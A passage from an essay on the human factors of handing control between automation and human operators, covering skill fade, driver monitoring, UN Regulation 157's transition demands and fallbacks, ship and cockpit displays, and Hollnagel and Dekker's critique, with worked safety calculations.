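Returning a task to the operator for ten minutes may restore attention, but it cannot maintain skills that fade over months. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, with simulator practice where that was unrealistic. She also noted that a simulator cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so training should teach general strategies as well as responses to particular faults.

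A useful schedule has to cover the skills that people are losing. Casner's pilots flew well by hand but made serious navigation errors when they had no flight computer. Hand-flying an approach every week would not have given them practice at working out their position from radio beacons. An airline could ask crews to work out their position this way occasionally in cruise, with the computer still running as a check. Plant operators could predict how a process will respond to a change before they look at the result. Either exercise would keep people thinking about the state of the system without giving up the protection of the automation.

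The evidence that practice helps comes mostly from studies like Ebbatson's, which compared pilots who already differed in how much they flew by hand. To find out whether practice itself helps, an airline could randomly assign some crews to extra practice and test all the crews months later with an unexpected failure.

Part-time manual work may not be enough in every job. If the Polish doctors' detection rate was lower because they lost skill or motivation, that loss occurred even though they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, which is far more manual work than most airlines would accept.

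### Cameras and steering sensors

Many cars with supervised automation now monitor their drivers. A sensor in the steering column measures the small forces a hand applies to the wheel, or a sensor in the rim detects touch. A camera facing the driver can estimate where the head and eyes are pointing. If the driver seems inattentive for too long, the car shows a warning, then usually adds a sound, and may finally switch off the assistance or slow down.

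This is only half of what Perrow proposed, which was for the person to do the work and the machine to check it. In these cars the machine checks whether the driver is watching, but it also does most of the driving.

A steering sensor doesn't detect whether a driver is looking at the road, and a driver can pass some sensors' checks by occasionally tugging the wheel. A camera is better suited to cases like the Uber crash in Tempe, where an alert might have made the operator look up from a phone to the road in time.

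Alerts may also restore attention for a while. Mackworth's observers improved sharply after a message urging them to try harder. But the effect could weaken if such messages came every few minutes and nothing ever happened.

However, drivers can watch the road with their hands on the wheel and still not be ready to take over. In the Swedish track test by Victor and colleagues, some drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it, expecting the car to act. A gaze-monitoring camera would not have warned them, and another reminder to watch the road would not have corrected their mistake.

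A car could check the driver's understanding more directly by asking for a decision that depends on the traffic, such as whether to approve a lane change. The driver would have to look for other vehicles and decide whether the gap was safe. This is closer to the questions that Perrow wanted machines to ask. The test would still be weak if drivers learned they could approve every request without looking, and it would give them more to do on a busy road.

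### The price of keeping people busy

All these remedies give up some of the benefits of automation. Perrow acknowledged that organisations which leave many decisions to their staff cost more to run, because they pay higher wages and have more waste and slack. He also proposed letting operators maintain their own equipment, but thought unions might resist this if it threatened other people's jobs.

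People who work by hand also make mistakes that the machine would have avoided. Keeping them active reduces harm only if

failures × fall in the chance of a bad takeover × harm from a bad takeover > extra routine errors × harm from each error

Suppose an automatic system fails once in 10,000 hours, and keeping the operator active cuts the chance of a bad takeover from 30 to 20 percent. That prevents one bad takeover in 100,000 hours. If the manual work causes one additional serious error in 50,000 hours, it causes two serious errors for each bad takeover it prevents, so it does more harm than good if the two are similarly harmful. This trade-off gets worse as the automation becomes more reliable, although more reliable automation may also make operators more complacent.

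These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the timing of manual work matters. A pilot can practise in clear weather with a colleague watching, when a small error does little harm. Returning a task to the operator in heavy traffic or during a difficult approach adds work when they have the least capacity for it. Idaszak and Hulin's active crews found even routine monitoring harder, and they might have tired of it over a full shift.

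Operators may also resent work that seems to exist only to keep them awake. Bainbridge mentioned the old practice of making operators keep a log so that they would pay attention to a steady process, but observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The hourly plotting on the *Royal Majesty* was a similar routine. It kept the officers active but could not reveal the error, because the positions they plotted came from the receiver that had lost its signal. Plotting a position from the independent radio receiver would have taken about as much effort and could have shown them that the ship was off course.

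## Designing the transfer itself

However well designers divide the work, some operators will be passive when the equipment fails. A long-haul crew cannot fly by hand all night, and people buy cars with conditional automation so that they can do something else while the car drives. Designers can accept this and change how the equipment hands over control.

### Warning and explanation

Some handovers are predictable. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves within a lane on motorways and similar roads. It calls a takeover request a transition demand. If the need for a driver is known in advance, for instance at a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. If the car meets roadworks or bad weather that it cannot handle, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects them.

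Some evidence suggests that early requests help. On the Swedish test track, none of the 33 drivers who got a request 9 or 18 seconds ahead hit the obstacle, although no group got a late request for comparison. But people may not use the extra time. The drivers in Iowa had 30 seconds' notice of their exit, and the largest group waited until the last ten seconds to take over.

A warning should also make clear what has failed and what still works. In *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, a report for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, Shorrock and Straeter (2004) point out that automation failures range from false output to complete loss of a function. These failures call for different responses. If a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft goes blank, the controller has to look for conflicts unaided, but if its predictions are false, the controller has to stop trusting a tool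 that seems to be working. A general fault light does not show which has happened. Regulation 157 requires at least a visual signal for a failure that affects the lane-keeping system, and a light could meet that rule without showing the driver what had failed.

A wrong explanation can do harm, as the false diagnosis did in the life-support experiment. A safer message would separate what the system has measured, such as falling pressure in one pipe, from what it infers, such as a leak.

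Operators also need to know how the situation developed. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to find this out. A display could show them the last half hour of the main readings. It should include the automation's corrections, because these hide a growing fault. On the Boeing 747 that lost engine power over the Pacific, a record of how hard the autopilot was correcting could have revealed the trouble while the aircraft still seemed to be flying normally.

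A trend also gives a rough idea of how much time is left:

time left = (limit − current reading) / rate of change

A display can show that a tank that is 70 percent full and rising by two percentage points a minute will be full in 15 minutes if nothing changes. The case for such displays rests mostly on design reasoning. The nearest experimental evidence comes from displays that let people follow a task while a computer does it.

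### Picking a task back up

Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez (1992), in *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits*, tested how well people resumed a task that a computer had been doing for them. Twenty staff of the US Naval Research Laboratory, two of them licensed pilots, tracked an enemy aircraft with a joystick and decided whether other approaching targets were hostile or neutral. The computer took over these decisions whenever the tracking became difficult and handed them back when it became easier.

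Some people saw the targets as symbols moving on a map, and others saw them as a table of changing figures. They entered their decisions on either a touchscreen or a keypad. Five people used each combination of display and input device. Ballas and colleagues compared the first decision after each handover with the seventh, about a minute later.

| Display | Input | Speed of the first decision |
|---|---|---|
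| Map | Touchscreen | About as fast as the seventh |
| Map | Keypad | Slower than the seventh |
| Table | Touchscreen | Slower than the seventh |
| Table | Keypad | Slow, and so was the seventh |

People with the map and touchscreen barely slowed down at the handover. Those with the table and keypad also showed little change, but only because they were slow both times. People with the map felt more aware of the situation when the task came back to them. They had noticed that activity picked up just before each handover, so they could anticipate it. People with the table saw the same events but did not notice this pattern.

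The handover slowed decisions less with the map than with the table when people had to judge how a target was moving, but more when they only had to read a colour. People who used the touchscreen tracked the enemy aircraft less well just after the handover, probably because both jobs involved aiming with the hand.

With only five people for each combination, these results need repeating. The automation also never failed, and it handed the task back at regular intervals. Still, the results should interest anyone who tests control rooms, because a test of ordinary operation would have missed the difference at the handover. Over all the decisions together, the four combinations did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy.

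### A display for someone who has been looking elsewhere

In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe proposes a display for people on shore who each monitor several unmanned ships. If an operator attending to one ship suddenly got an alarm from another, a window would open with only the information relevant to the problem. It would show how the ship's computer interprets the situation and what it plans to do, and give the operator a simple way to override the plan. A countdown would show how long the operator has to decide, and what the computer will do if they don't.

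In one sketch, another vessel approaches from the right and has priority. A solid green line marks the course the computer has chosen. Dashed green lines mark other courses that comply with the collision rules, and yellow and red lines mark courses that break them. The operator can click on a different line or, as a last resort, take over with a joystick.

The display is for decisions that must take effect within one to ten minutes, and the computer handles anything more urgent. It may start its preferred action while the operator is still reading. Porathe contrasts this with Air France 447, where the automation handed the aircraft to a crew who were not ready. On these ships the computer would always have a plan, though Porathe admits that nobody can fully achieve this goal.

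The display is only a proposal. Porathe wrote during the pandemic and did no interviews or tests with users. Its main weakness, as he points out, is that the window will not open if the computer has not detected a problem, and will contain the wrong information if the computer has misdiagnosed one. The display would probably not have helped the *Royal Majesty*, whose receiver presented its estimates as valid positions. The countdown is also a problem, because an operator who agrees with the computer and one who has fallen asleep both do nothing.

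### Handing over in stages

A system can also hand over the job in stages. Regulation 157 permits this in a small way. After the driver switches off the lane keeping, the car may give some steering support and gradually reduce it, so that the driver gets used to steering again. Drivers in the Iowa simulator steered less steadily in the first half minute than in the next, which suggests that such support should last roughly half a minute. However, the regulation does not require the support, and the Iowa study did not test whether it helps.

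Sharing control can leave people unsure who is doing what. Under the regulation, a driver who brakes without holding the wheel slows the car but does not switch the system off. Instead, the system issues a transition demand. This is a sensible protection against an accidental kick of the pedal, but for a moment the driver controls the speed while the car steers. The regulation avoids longer confusion by forbidding the car from automatically switching to another mode that continuously steers or controls speed. A driver who has taken over therefore controls both, although emergency braking and stability control stay on.

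Someone also has to confirm that the transfer has happened. The captain of the *Torrey Canyon* ordered a turn while the steering was still on automatic, and lost time finding out why the ship did not turn. During a transition demand, a car that meets Regulation 157 can switch off lane keeping when the driver takes hold of the wheel, but only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive. It can do this by detecting that the driver is looking at the road or mirrors, or that the driver's head is turned mainly towards the driving task.

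These signs are better than a hand on the wheel alone, but the crashes in the earlier Swedish experiment showed that they do not prove the driver has understood. The drivers who crashed were never asked to take over, so a clear request might have helped some of them.

The car can also protect a driver who acts too quickly. If the driver steers into the path of another vehicle while lane keeping is still on, the car may weaken or block the steering. This might have helped the drivers in Gold's simulator, since few of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first.

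In a control room, other people can help after the transfer. Perrow suggested designing equipment that maintenance staff could easily run in an emergency. Operators would then have more help when they most needed it, but the maintenance staff would also need time to learn what was going on.

### Making more time

Perrow recommended delays and reversible steps to allow discretion, and they would also give operators more time to recover. He also recommended buffers, which keep a failure in one part of a process from disturbing the others, and expected all these features to make recovery faster and safer.

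A storage tank between two stages of a chemical plant is a buffer. If the first stage fails, the second can keep running for

time = amount stored / rate of use

With 6,000 litres in the tank and a flow of 200 litres a minute, the operator has 30 minutes before the second stage runs dry. Without the tank, the operator would have almost no time.

Reversible steps let an operator test an explanation of the failure. If opening a valve should lower the pressure and does not, the operator can close it and reconsider. But the effects of a step have to be reversible too. The operators at Three Mile Island could turn the cooling water back up, but that could not repair the fuel that had already overheated.

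Perrow mentions the DC-10 that crashed near Chicago in 1979 as an example of missing protection. An engine tore away on takeoff, and the damage allowed the slats on that side to retract. Slats are movable surfaces that help a wing produce lift at low speed. The crew did not know the slats had retracted, and the wing stalled.

Buffers are expensive and take up space, and a large store of a dangerous chemical is a hazard. A buffer can also hide a failure, because readings in the second stage stay normal while the tank empties. If the first alarm comes from the second stage, the operator will have lost most of the 30 minutes before learning that anything is wrong. The alarm therefore needs to respond to the falling level in the tank.

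### A car that stops if nobody takes over

The surest way to deal with an unready operator is to have a system that can make itself safe. Regulation 157 tries to require this in detail. It took effect in January 2021 and limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h. A revision in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes by themselves during a fallback manoeuvre, and keeps the 60 km/h limit for other cars. The United Nations lists 57 parties that apply the regulation. *UN R157* (2025), a GlobalAutoRegs page that tracks the regulation, describes four later supplements, none of which changes the timing of the handover.

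The sequence below is for a car that keeps travelling at 130 km/h, starts its fallback as early as the regulation normally allows, and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most it should normally aim for.

| Time since the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Shuts off films and games on its own screens. Keeps driving. |
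| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, including something the driver can feel |
| 10 s | Switches on its hazard lights and starts the fallback manoeuvre |
| About 19 s | Comes to a stop |

The car travels 361 metres in the first ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking, or about 520 metres in all. If the driver must take over at an exit, the car has to issue the takeover request at least that far ahead, unless it slows down sooner. At 60 km/h the total is about 200 metres.

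The car keeps driving during the ten seconds and must be able to stop for a blocked lane, so the driver does not have to respond within that time to avoid a crash. In the earlier example, a driver who started to brake after eight seconds hit the obstacle because the car had kept its speed until then. A car that complied with Regulation 157 would have to brake for the obstacle itself. If the driver responds slowly, the usual result should be an unnecessary stop.

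The car also has to check that the driver is available. It needs at least two signs within the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate movement of the head. Without them it must give a warning, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. For a driver who collapses just after giving the last of these signs, the longest time before the car stops is then

30 s + 15 s + 10 s + 9 s = 64 s

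At 130 km/h the car would cover more than two kilometres in that time. This is the distance if the manufacturer starts the fallback at the earliest moment allowed, and that clause of the regulation sets no later limit. Someone absorbed in a film can also pass the check, since people blink and move their heads while watching. The check establishes that the driver could respond, but shows little about whether they know what is happening on the road.

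The protection is weakest when the car has a serious failure, such as in its brakes or power supply. The regulation then allows the fallback to start immediately and allows for the possibility that the system may no longer meet all its requirements. The car also cannot request a takeover for a failure it has not detected. The Uber car in Tempe, for instance, did not detect in time that it was about to hit Elaine Herzberg.

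The fallback also moves some of the risk to other people. A car that cannot reach the hard shoulder may stop in its lane, where the drivers behind have to notice and avoid it.

A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for cars that need no driver on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). It was not yet in force in early December. Countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026), a period that began at the end of July. Manufacturers will have to monitor how their cars perform on the road and report the results (UN News, 2026). Regulation 157 already requires a recorder that lets investigators reconstruct the interactions between car and driver. Such records could include successful takeovers, which accident reports leave out.

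### Where stopping is not safe

An aircraft in flight can't pull over and stop as a car can. Its fallback has to keep it flying, preferably without relying on the information that has just failed. For example, an autopilot that lost its airspeed readings in level cruise might hold the nose angle and engine power from a moment earlier. In calm air the speed would then change slowly, giving the crew time to look at their instruments. This would be much less safe in severe turbulence, or if the other instruments were also wrong.

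Stopping can be the wrong choice at sea too. Porathe describes an earlier research project in which an unmanned ship was supposed to stop if it lost contact with the shore. He thinks the best action depends on where the ship is. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, it might as well carry on for a while. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it should check for other ships, leave the lane, and then stop or anchor while broadcasting recorded warnings.

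In a nuclear plant, automatic shutdown is only the first step of the fallback. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut itself down early in the accident, but the fuel kept producing heat and still needed cooling.

A fallback also needs to be somewhat independent of the system it replaces. Shorrock and Straeter warn that a single cause can disable several backups at once, as ice did with the speed probes on Air France 447. Three identical sensors protect against one breaking, but much less against weather that affects them all.

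### Practising surprises

Airlines can also prepare pilots for handovers that designers have not made easy, but ordinary practice is not always enough. The pilots in Landman's stall experiment and both copilots of Air France 447 had recently practised for the kind of failure that surprised them.

One remedy is to make practice unpredictable. In a 2018 simulator study, Landman and colleagues trained two groups of ten pilots to handle the same control problems. One group's practice was varied and unpredictable, while the other group knew what to expect. The first group then did better in a surprise test. This is encouraging, but the groups were small, and the study did not follow the pilots through months of routine flying.

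Training may need to be varied as well as surprising, which could explain why airline training with puzzling instrument readings did not seem to help Casner's pilots. Pilots can learn to recognise a handful of surprises as easily as they learn any other exercise. An airline could instead vary the fault, its timing and the misleading signs around it, and teach a habit that works in all these cases, such as comparing a suspect reading with an independent instrument.

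### The operator whom designers did not imagine

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to much of the thinking behind these remedies. They argue that engineers treat variation in human performance as a defect, and use training, procedures, design and automation to reduce it. But designers cannot foresee everything, so the work people actually do always differs from the work designers imagine, and people have to adapt. If a design made them behave predictably, they could no longer make up for what the designers had missed.

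One of their examples comes from a 1996 study of operating theatres. A new monitoring system did not show anaesthetic teams what they needed during heart surgery. The system worked because technicians made up for this before each operation by connecting and labelling the sensors in a particular way and rearranging the display. They did this so routinely that the teams called the result the "normal" screen.

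Hollnagel and Dekker also explain how an interface can prevent such adaptation. They describe a machine as a finite automaton, which has a limited set of internal states and recognises a limited set of inputs. A fixed rule, λ, determines what happens next:

next state = λ(current state, input)

An input that the designers did not provide for may have no effect, or may put the machine into an unexpected state. The user therefore has to choose from the options the machine offers, and in this respect has to act like an automaton too. In Porathe's display, the joystick is essential because it is the only way an operator can take a course that the computer has not drawn.

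Hollnagel and Dekker's most serious example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019. Software pushed the nose down, and the manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training. Hollnagel and Dekker say that pilots never learned that the software existed, so they could not prepare for it. This fits the first crash better than the second. Before the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about the software and the regulator had ordered a procedure for dealing with it, but the crew still lost control. Knowledge and a procedure were evidently not enough in the time the crew had.

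Hollnagel and Dekker argue from examples and report no experiment. Most of their examples are of people whose adaptations helped or who had no chance to adapt, but people also improvise badly. The pilots who left out steps in the stall experiment do not seem to have been adapting to anything, since the standard recovery suited the unexpected stall as well as the expected one.

The life-support experiment allows a rough test of the objection, because the aid gave people an answer that was usually right and once wrong. When it was right, nearly all of them diagnosed the fault correctly, compared with 91 percent of people without an aid. When it was wrong, 57 percent of the people who had it reached the right diagnosis, compared with 93 percent of those without one. Suppose the aid is wrong about a share p of all faults, and count "nearly all" as 100 percent. The shares of correct diagnoses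 are then

with the aid: (1 − p) × 100% + p × 57%

without it: (1 − p) × 91% + p × 93%

The two are equal when p is about 0.2, so on these figures the aid does more good than harm unless it is wrong about more than one fault in five. The estimate is crude because it treats all errors as equally serious and depends on a single false diagnosis. People might also trust the aid less after noticing that it was wrong.

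Handovers are not a fair sample of faults. The automation deals with most of the failures that its designers foresaw, and the operator gets many of those that they did not. An aid that is wrong about one fault in fifty overall could therefore be wrong much more often about the faults that reach a person, and an operator who is allowed only to accept its answer will have to accept those wrong answers too. So although few engineers would install an aid that was wrong about a fifth of all faults, the calculation may not favour them as much as it seems to.
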